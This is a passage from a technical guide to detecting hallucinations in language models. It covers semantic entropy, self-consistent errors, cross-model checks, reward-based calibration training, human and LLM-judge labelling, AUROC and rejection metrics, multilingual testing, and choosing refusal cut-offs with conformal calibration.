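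*Too Consistent to Detect* compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues had inferred from models released in 2023 that confabulations are a principal category of error, but this may be less true of larger models. The nine models date from 2024, so the comparison does not show whether the same is true of current ones.

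The count of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. Suppose a single choice between two tokens determines the answer, and the wrong token has a probability of 90% at temperature 1. All 15 samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time at temperature 1, but 83% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors counted as self-consistent would probably have produced disagreement at temperature 1.

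### How far detectors fall

*Too Consistent to Detect* tested which methods can still find these errors by running several detectors on two sets of answers. Both sets included right answers, but the wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table shows the AUROC, averaged here over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
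|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the second set because the responses agreed fully whenever the answer was wrong. Its score fell below 0.5 because responses to some correctly answered questions varied a little, which gave those answers higher entropy than the wrong ones. The other rows are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't force those detectors to do worse. Their lower scores suggest that token probabilities and internal states also contain less evidence of such errors.

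*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. With five responses at temperature 0.7, average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Aichberger and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.847 for ordinary sampling on TruthfulQA with older models, so the result depends heavily on the model and the settings.

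Pawar and colleagues tested whether token probabilities help detect hallucinations when all the responses fall into one cluster. Their score adds the average token entropy to the variation in confidence between responses. The median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for other answers on six of the seven sets of tasks. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the set, scored below the median for the other answers. This share would be about 50% if the score were uninformative.

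### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that it does not share. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be low partly because the Llama model is larger and makes fewer errors.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools the responses of several models, takes a majority vote and calculates semantic entropy over the whole pool. Suppose one model names the wrong city in all ten of its responses, and two others name the right city in all ten of theirs. The first model's own entropy is 0, but the pool splits 20 to 10, which gives an entropy of 0.64, and the right answer wins the vote. If two of the three models name the same wrong city, the entropy is still 0.64 but the wrong answer wins.

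*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar a model's responses are to each other and to those of other models, and adds the gap to the usual measure of disagreement within one model. If the average similarity is 0.95 within the model and 0.60 between models, the gap is 0.35. The method was tested on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten long-form tasks. When a model agreed with itself, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Adding the gap improved the ranking of answers by risk.

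These methods require extra responses from every model. *Too Consistent to Detect* avoids this by giving the first model's answer to a second model, which reads it without generating a response. One classifier scores the answer using the first model's internal state, another uses the second model's, and the final score is a weighted average of their scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the classifiers were trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on one set and tested on the other.

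Much of the gain can come from the second model alone. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier using Qwen's internal state had an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a classifier for Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC to 0.879, but the Llama classifier reached 0.874 by itself. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also helped, giving a combined AUROC of 0.845.

### Rewording the question or raising the temperature

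In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewording the question exposed some repeated errors, including the one about whether 3691 is prime. A misconception may be harder to expose this way, because the training data probably contains it in many wordings.

Raising the temperature gives mixed results. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both token probabilities and agreement in meaning, then varied the sampling temperature. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose responses formed a single cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. The classifiers' average AUROC rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2, but on ambiguous questions it fell from 0.700 to 0.461. A tester who raises the temperature therefore needs marked answers to find out whether the extra disagreement is useful.

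### Reading internal states

Classifiers that read internal states did better than semantic entropy on misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* gives AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for such classifiers on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. However, these classifiers lose accuracy on a different set of questions, dropping from 0.81 to 0.75 in the table above.

Comparing the internal states of several responses, without training a classifier, is less promising. Liang and colleagues tested one such score, INSIDE, on multiple-choice questions. It did no better than chance because the internal states were nearly identical across responses.

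All these tests used questions that models got wrong for whatever reason, so they do not show whether a classifier would detect deliberate deception. When a model is deceptive, its internal state might represent the correct answer even though the text contradicts it.

### Training a model so that its wrong answers disagree

Another approach is to change the model itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common form of training in which a model generates several responses to a question and a program checks each one. Right responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely.

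Yu and colleagues argue that this reward alone can't make agreement a reliable sign of correctness. Wrong responses get 0 whether or not they agree with each other, so the model can learn to repeat one wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), adds a second reward based on agreement. A right response earns the share of the other responses that agree with it, and a wrong response earns the share that disagree with it. Suppose three of eight responses give the right answer, four give the same wrong answer and one gives a different wrong answer. With equal weights, the rewards are:

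| Response | Correctness | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three right responses | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1.29 |
| Each of the four matching wrong responses | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The other wrong response | 0 | 7/7 = 1 | 1.00 |

The right responses have the highest total, and the repeated wrong answer has the lowest. The agreement reward alone would favour the isolated wrong response over the right ones. When the researchers trained a Llama model with only that reward, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions. They therefore use both rewards and gradually raise the weight of the second from 0.8 to 1.2.

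They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with 16 responses per question. They converted semantic entropy (SE) into a confidence using exp(−SE), which is 1 when all responses agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two meanings. The table gives the average AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping questions by confidence. A lower ECE is better.

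| Model | ECE, original | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, CSR | AUROC, original | AUROC, correctness reward only | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Rewarding correctness alone changed both measures only slightly, which supports the argument. CSR's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone, though it fell further behind in some cases. On HotpotQA, for example, correctness training raised Llama's accuracy from 19% to 31%, while CSR raised it to 27%.

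When the researchers applied four sampling-based scores other than semantic entropy to the same responses, CSR still had the better result in 23 of 24 comparisons. It also reduced the number of responses needed. On HotpotQA, eight responses from the CSR version of Llama gave an AUROC of at least 0.90, compared with 0.74 for 32 responses from the original.

CSR requires reference answers and the ability to train the model. If a reference answer contains a misconception, the training will reward agreement on it. The experiments cover only short answers, and longer ones would need a different way to judge whether two responses match.

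### Questions with several acceptable answers

Responses can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Pawar and colleagues give the example "How many jury members [are] in a criminal trial?", for which the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Ten responses could split among these numbers and all be correct. If a model answered 12 every time, the agreement would hide the ambiguity.

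Semantic entropy can still give some indication of errors on such questions. Its AUROC for GPT-5.4 was 0.62 on the ambiguous questions, about the same as on HotpotQA. The score is most misleading for individual questions like the one about juries, where a high value does not indicate an error.

A clear question can have many right answers. If a model is asked to name a continent and names each of the seven equally often, the semantic entropy is 1.95 nats even though every answer is right. The tester can instead ask for the complete list and check whether the lists match. If the task requires only one example, the tester should check each answer separately, since the answers need not match.

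For opinions, agreement shows only that the model takes a stable position. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the responses to an opinion question all took the same stance but phrased it in many ways, so token probabilities suggested uncertainty. Another model might give a different reasonable view each time, and there would be no answer key to mark any of them wrong.

In creative work, variety may be the goal. Differences among ten poems about the sea are not errors, and ten identical poems might disappoint the person who asked for them. If a story contains real dates or names, the tester can extract those claims and check them without scoring the plot.

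### Separating an unclear question from missing knowledge

A tester can often find the cause of disagreement by clarifying the question and sampling again. *U-Space* (2026) uses a prompt in which a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity. The question is how many crates were loaded. The answer is 30 if "it" means the morning van and 48 if "it" means the evening van, so a five-to-five split between these answers is reasonable.

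In the clarified version, the morning van was loaded to three quarters of capacity. If all ten new responses give 30, the original question was unclear. If they still differ, the model probably can't do the calculation reliably. The tester should try the other interpretation too, because the model may handle only one of the two correctly.

When both causes are present, the tester can separate them with entropy. Suppose the jury question becomes two questions, one about England and one about Scotland, where the correct answers are 12 and 15. The tester draws ten responses to each:

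| Question | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| England | 12 in all ten | 0 |
| Scotland | 15 in eight, 12 in two | 0.50 |
| Both sets together | 12 in twelve, 15 in eight | 0.67 |

The average entropy of the two clarified questions is 0.25, which measures the uncertainty that remains once the jurisdiction is clear. The rest of the combined entropy, 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42, comes from the difference between the two questions. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the missing jurisdiction, but the model's answers about Scotland also vary.

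This calculation depends on the tester finding the relevant interpretations. If the tester doesn't know what is unclear, they can ask the model to state its assumptions with each answer. For example, "twelve in England" and "fifteen in Scotland" do not conflict, although a program that extracts only the numbers would treat them as conflicting. The clarification must not contain the answer, because agreement would then show only that the model can copy it.

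A model's internal states may eventually help to identify why its responses disagree. *U-Space* compared a model's average internal state on ambiguous prompts with its average on clarified versions of them. The vocabulary words closest to the difference included "ambiguous", "various" and a Chinese phrase meaning "depending on locale". This test used only 12 examples, so sampling responses to a clarified question is still the more practical check.

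### Four cases and the next check

At first, a tester knows only whether the responses agree. Once the main answer has been graded, its grade and whether the responses agree together suggest what to check next.

| Responses | Main answer | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | The model knows the answer, or it always chooses the same acceptable one | Reword the question to see whether the answer is stable, and look for other valid interpretations |
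| Agree | Wrong | A misconception, a reasoning fault, deception or a clustering error | Read the responses to confirm that they match, then ask a model from another family and consult a reliable source |
| Disagree | Right | An unclear question, several right answers, a harmless difference in detail or a lucky draw | Clarify the question and the required level of detail, then sample again |
| Disagree | Wrong | Confabulation, or an error in calculation or reasoning | Supply a reliable source and sample again, and withhold the answer if the responses still conflict |

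## Testing the score against human judgement

Testing whether a score identifies errors requires answers that people have marked right or wrong. Labelling them takes skill and time, and the labelling method can affect which score looks best.

### Choosing questions and reference answers

The questions should match what real users will ask in subject, difficulty and wording. A random sample of past questions is usually safer than a hand-picked set, but it still needs checking. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) built a multilingual test from Wikipedia facts for *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* and rejected several types of question. The answer to more than half the questions about continents was "Antarctica", questions about heads of government had outdated reference answers, and questions about discoverers were ambiguous.

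Writing the reference answers may require a subject expert. In the sotorasib example, a non-expert can see that "G12D" differs from the reference "G12C", but it takes a pharmacologist to know whether "the switch-II pocket of mutant KRAS" is also acceptable. Experts are most useful for writing references, listing acceptable alternatives and settling disputes, while trained non-experts can often compare short answers with a finished reference.

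### What counts as a right answer

The tester must also decide what the labels mean. Liang and colleagues point out that papers often leave this unstated. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish answers that the reference fully supports from answers that are factually correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, used a third rule. Their labellers judged, without using outside knowledge, whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and they accepted extra details that didn't contradict the reference.

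Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics and the reference is "Stockholm":

| Answer | Fully supported by the reference | Same meaning as the reference | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Right | Right | Right |
| Stockholm, the capital of Sweden | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Stockholm, the capital of Norway | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Oslo | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

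Labellers following different rules would disagree on the two middle answers even if none of them made a mistake. For questions without a supplied source, factual correctness is usually what users care about, but it takes the longest to check because labellers may have to look up the extra details.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two people should label the answers independently, without seeing the uncertainty scores. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

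κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on 90 of 100 answers and each marks 50 as wrong. They would agree half the time by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. If they still agree on 90 but each marks 20 as wrong, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.69. The tester should therefore report kappa alongside the percentage of matching labels.

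Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers and a second label 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). If kappa is much lower than this for short factual answers, the instructions may need revising, as in the cluster audit, before the labellers start a new batch. Deleting disputed answers instead would make the test easier than real use.

### How long 400 responses take

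The estimate below is for 400 short responses, each to a different question. It assumes that reference answers already exist, that a quarter of the responses require a search, and that the labellers disagree on 10%. The times per item are also assumptions.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Select questions and check reference answers | 400 × 3 minutes | 20 |
| Write instructions and train the labellers | Fixed allowance | 6 |
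| Label every response twice | 2 × (300 × 1 minute + 100 × 6 minutes) | 30 |
| Settle disputes with a third person | 40 × 5 minutes × 3 people | 10 |
| Total | | 66 |

This is a little over eight working days for one person. If the second labeller checks only 100 responses, the total falls to about 47 hours, but mistakes in the other 300 are harder to find. If an expert has to write each reference answer from scratch, taking 15 minutes for each, the original total rises to 146 hours.

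Long responses take far more work to label. The biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested had about 23 claims each, so 400 of them would contain about 9,200 claims. At one minute per claim, a single labeller would need about 153 hours. Timing the first 20 responses gives a better estimate.

### How word overlap penalises long answers

To avoid this work, many researchers label answers automatically by comparing their words with the reference. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A common rule is to mark an answer as right if its F1 is above 0.3.

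*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), by Janiak and colleagues, gives an example where the reference answer for the publication date of *Pride and Prejudice* is "1813". The model's answer is a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the same year. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15 and the rule marks it as wrong. In another example, the answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the rule marks it as right.

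Such mistakes would do limited damage if they were unrelated to the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues derive the effect of unrelated labelling errors on the AUROC, and their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. The labelling errors lower both values but don't change which is higher.

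The ranking of uncertainty scores can change if the correctness labels share a bias with one of the scores. A score based on raw response probability rates long answers as uncertain, and labels based on word overlap tend to mark long answers as wrong. The score then looks better at detecting errors than it is, because some of those errors are correct answers with extra words.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven labelling methods, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed when they changed only the labelling method. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with the uncertainty scores under most word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

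The researchers had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The two automatic methods that best matched their labels were a larger Qwen model that compared the answer with the reference, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent. Using ROUGE-L recall alone removes the penalty for length, but a response can then pass by listing several answers if one is right.

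### What happens when the labels improve

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much detectors depend on word-overlap labels. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of factual questions, sampling ten responses per question at temperature 1. For each question, they also generated a separate low-temperature answer and labelled it twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows the AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, with no solved examples in the prompt.

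| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore (spread of internal states) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With word-overlap labels, answer length outperformed every other score in the table for both models, but semantic entropy came first with the judge's labels. Switching to the judge's labels lowered perplexity's AUROC for Mistral from about 0.85 to about 0.58, removing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing (0.5). The paper describes this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the loss by the lower AUROC; dividing by the higher one gives 31%.

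The labels also changed how accurate the model appeared. Word overlap scored 8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge scored 39% as correct. Adding five solved examples to the prompt brought the two scores closer, to 21% and 36%, probably because the model then gave shorter answers that looked more like the references.

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to check the judge. Their agreement score was 0.72 with the judge and 0.14 with word overlap. The researchers chose these answers to examine cases where the two automatic labels conflicted, so the gap between the scores is larger than it would be on a typical set of answers.

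Wrong answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels, so length can still be a real sign of error. When the prompts included solved examples, the average length of the ten responses had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Any new score should therefore have to outperform a simple word count.

These results don't undermine the main comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to decide whether sentence-length answers matched the reference answers. But GPT-4 did not check facts beyond the reference answers, so the correctness labels still depend on how the tester defines a right answer.

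### Checking a language model that acts as judge

Even a strong judge can apply the wrong definition. Valjakka and colleagues asked seven language models to label 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. They used one prompt to ask whether the reference supported the answer and another to ask whether the answer was factually correct. The table gives each judge's kappa with the main human labeller, averaged here over the three models that wrote the answers.

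| Judge | Prompt about support | Prompt about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinated, while the human labeller marked only 153. When the researchers removed extra details from a set of answers, the judge rejected 23% of the correct ones, down from 53%, which supports their explanation. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, the definition in the prompt affected the results, but the amount of structure in the instructions made no detectable difference.

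A tester measuring factual correctness should tell the judge not to reject a detail just because the reference omits it. To check the judge, people should then label a random sample of perhaps 100 answers and count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model to judge answers and to calculate the uncertainty score, because its mistakes could affect both.

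### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones? | AUROC |
| How accurate are the remaining answers if the system refuses the most doubtful questions? | Rejection accuracy |
| Does 80% confidence mean an 80% chance of being right? | Calibration error |

To calculate rejection accuracy, the tester sorts the answers by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones and finds the share of the rest that are right. Suppose ten answers, from most to least certain, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Six of the ten are right, or 60%. Removing the two most uncertain answers leaves six right out of eight, or 75%.

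| Questions refused | Answers left | Right answers left | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the rejection curve. Refusing more questions sometimes lowers accuracy, because the system discards a correct answer. The wrong answer in fourth place, which could be an error the model makes consistently, remains until the system has refused seven questions.

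The average of the ten accuracies is 0.81. Refusing questions at random would give about 0.60, and a perfect ordering would give 0.89. Both of these values depend on the model's original accuracy, so one model can have a higher rejection curve than another because it answers more questions correctly, even if its uncertainty score is no better.

The AUROC in this example is 0.83, but neither it nor the rejection curve measures calibration. Suppose 100 answers have 90% confidence and 75 are right, while another 100 have 60% confidence and 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, and their average, the expected calibration error, is 10 points.

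### Why small differences often mean nothing

An AUROC from a limited set of answers is only an estimate, and a different random set would give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true value. For a measured AUROC of 0.75, the Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives these ranges:

| Answers | Wrong answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
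| 400 | 120 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

The number of wrong answers matters as well as the total, so a very accurate model needs a larger test.

To compare two scores on the same answers, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between them. The bootstrap is a simple way to do this:

1. Draw 400 answers at random from the original 400, allowing repeats.
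2. Calculate both AUROCs on this new set and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range includes zero, the test has not shown which score is better. When the set contains several answers to each question, the tester should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question are likely to succeed or fail together.

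McCabe and colleagues used this kind of uncertainty to produce the ranges of ranks given earlier. They calculated a confidence interval for every AUROC. Then, for each model and question set, they simulated 100 contests between each pair of scores, drawing new AUROCs from the estimated distributions each time. As a result, five scores share ranks 7 to 11.

These confidence intervals do not account for errors in the labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that changing only the judge can shift an AUROC by several hundredths, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on one set of labels is weak evidence that one score is better. A small lead is more convincing if it appears across several models, question sets and judges.

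### Testing in another language

A score tested in English needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it in another language. Datta and colleagues compared detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and the models also answered multiple-choice questions in every language except Urdu.

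Native speakers checked the Hindi, Bengali and Urdu translations, and an intermediate speaker checked the German ones. They judged about 90% of a 600-item sample correct, and most of the errors were misspelled names. During development, some translation programs translated the company name "Future Shop" into Hindi as "shop of the future", a mistake that someone who doesn't read Hindi would miss.

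Native speakers also chose the similarity threshold for semantic entropy, after an internal evaluation. The researchers grouped 20 responses per question with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, and treated responses as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.75. Too high a threshold could separate two spellings of the same name, and too low a threshold could merge two different places.

Spelling affected the correctness labels too. The program marked a translated factual answer as right if it contained the reference text. A person checked 750 of these labels and agreed with 78% to 100% of them, depending on the language and type of question. Agreement was lowest for Bengali answers about official languages. The program marked one Bengali answer wrong because it correctly named Kingstown as a capital but spelled it differently from the reference. If the encoder also treats such spellings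 as different meanings, the labels and the uncertainty score share a bias, as they can with length.

The detectors that read internal states did better than those that compared responses, including semantic entropy, but they had the advantage of labelled training data. The table gives results for one detector that reads internal states on the questions about capitals, averaged over the four models.

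| Language | Model accuracy | AUROC, trained in the same language | AUROC, trained in English | AUROC, trained in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Accuracy fell much more than AUROC when the detector had training data in the language. A detector trained only in English did little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, so collecting labels in those languages made a large difference.

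The researchers conclude that detectors are relatively robust in these languages, but this conclusion covers only how well they rank answers. In Urdu, even a perfect detector would have to refuse 74 of every 100 questions about capitals to remove all the errors, compared with 23 in English. A tester deciding whether a system is usable in Urdu should therefore check rejection accuracy as well as the AUROC.

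### Checklist for judging a published result

1. Find out where the questions came from and whether they resemble the intended use. Check for outdated references, ambiguous wording and one answer that dominates.
2. Look for the definition of a right answer, especially how the labellers treated true or false details missing from the reference.
3. Check who made the labels. Technical answers need access to subject experts, and translated questions need native speakers.
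4. If a program or language model made the labels, look for its agreement with people on a random sample, using the same definition of a right answer.
5. Look for kappa, the number of answers that two people labelled, and the method for settling disputes.
6. Check whether the score beats answer length. Be cautious if the labels depend on word overlap.
7. Match the measure to the claim. An AUROC alone does not support a claim about accuracy after refusals or about probabilities.
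8. Find the number of wrong answers and the confidence interval for the difference between methods.
9. Check whether the researchers chose thresholds and other settings on separate questions from those in the final test.
10. See whether the result holds for other models, subjects and languages, and whether the detector needed new training data for each.

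## Setting a cut-off and paying for the measurement

Once a score has passed its tests, the system needs a rule for acting on it. It can give the answer, add a warning, search for evidence or pass the question to a person. Liang and colleagues also list asking the user to clarify the question and having the model review its reasoning. The tester uses labelled answers to choose the cut-off scores for each action.

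### Weighing missed errors against needless refusals

In this invented example, a tester has labelled 400 answers, found 120 of them wrong, and calculated discrete semantic entropy from ten responses to each question.

| Semantic entropy (nats) | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| 0.51 to 0.80 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 0.81 to 1.20 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
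| Above 1.20 | 40 | 34 | 85% |

A higher cut-off lets through more errors but withholds fewer correct answers. The best choice depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless refusal. The next table gives each needless refusal a penalty of 1. Its last three columns show the total penalty if each missed error has a penalty of 1, 3 or 10.

| Highest score answered | Missed errors | Needless refusals | Cost at 1 | Cost at 3 | Cost at 10 |
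|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answer | 0 | 280 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| 0 | 18 | 118 | 136 | 172 | 298 |
| 0.50 | 32 | 62 | 94 | 158 | 382 |
| 0.80 | 56 | 26 | 82 | 194 | 586 |
| 1.20 | 86 | 6 | 92 | 264 | 866 |
| Always answer | 120 | 0 | 120 | 360 | 1,200 |

The best cut-off is 0.80 if withholding a correct answer is as bad as missing an error, and 0.50 if missing an error is three times as bad. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy is never to answer. Even when all ten responses agree, 10% of the answers are wrong, and no cut-off on this score can separate those errors from the correct answers.

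The sotorasib question scored 0.90, so the system would withhold the answer under any of the three weightings of the two mistakes, even though G12C is correct. If the tester merged the vague response with the G12C responses, the score would be 0.61 and the system would answer when both mistakes are weighted equally. The tester therefore has to settle the clustering rule before choosing a cut-off.

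The system could do more than refuse when it is in doubt. It could answer when the score is 0, add a warning for scores up to 0.50, search a reliable source for scores up to 1.20, and pass anything higher to a person. The sotorasib question would lead to a search, and the drug's official label would show whether G12C or G12D is correct. A person would review 40 of the 400 questions.

### Aiming for an error rate

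Costs can be hard to estimate, so some testers start from the error rate they will accept. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the highest cut-off that keeps the share of wrong answers among those given within the target. In the invented data, a 20% target gives a cut-off of 0.80, at which 18% of the answers given are wrong. A 10% target gives a cut-off of 0, and no cut-off meets a 5% target.

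Real scores have the same problem. When Phillips and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused nearly every question. Adding a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right, let the system reach lower error rates. The probe generally helped across four models and three question sets, but combining it with semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest medical questions. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all the answers were short.

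Some refusals are unavoidable whatever the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share as:

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the target error rate is 10%, it must refuse at least 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of the questions. Only a score that ranked every wrong answer above every right one could achieve this minimum. In the invented data, reaching 10% means refusing 55% of the questions, so more than half of the refusals are due to the score's imperfect ranking.

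### What conformal calibration guarantees

An error rate measured on 400 answers may not hold for the next 400. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a cut-off so that a stated rate holds on average for new questions. It makes no promise about any single question. In the version that Karimi and colleagues use, with the standard correction for sample size, the steps are:

1. Collect questions like those the system will receive. Generate and score the answers exactly as the system will, and label them.
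2. Keep the scores of the correct answers and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerance α, such as 10%. If there are n correct answers, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. Answer a new question if its score is no higher than the cut-off.

The invented data contain 280 correct answers, so the cut-off is the 253rd-lowest of their scores. Since 254 correct answers score 0.80 or less, the cut-off falls at or just below 0.80. On average, the system will then accept at least 90% of the questions it would answer correctly.

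That does not limit errors to 10%. With a cut-off of 0.80, 18% of the answers given are wrong. In their abstract, Karimi and colleagues promise a limit on errors among accepted answers, but their theorem covers only the acceptance of correct ones.

Adaptive conformal semantic entropy rescales semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 and raises it when the largest cluster is small or loosely grouped. In the paper's example, nine of ten responses name Sydney as Australia's capital. The adjustment raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.58, so the system withholds the wrong answer. If all ten had named Sydney, the score would have been 0 before and after the adjustment.

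The paper reports these results:

| Tolerance | Questions accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 76% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 17.8% |

The error rates stay below the tolerance, but the acceptance rates don't fit the stated rule. Under that rule, a higher tolerance lowers the cut-off, so the system should accept fewer questions, but it accepts more. The acceptance rates would make sense if the researchers had tuned the cut-off to the error rate among accepted answers. They also used embedding similarity both to label answers against a reference and to group responses, so the labels and the score may share mistakes.

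Other methods do control errors among accepted answers, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). Kotte's simplest version adds a safety margin to the observed error rate:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

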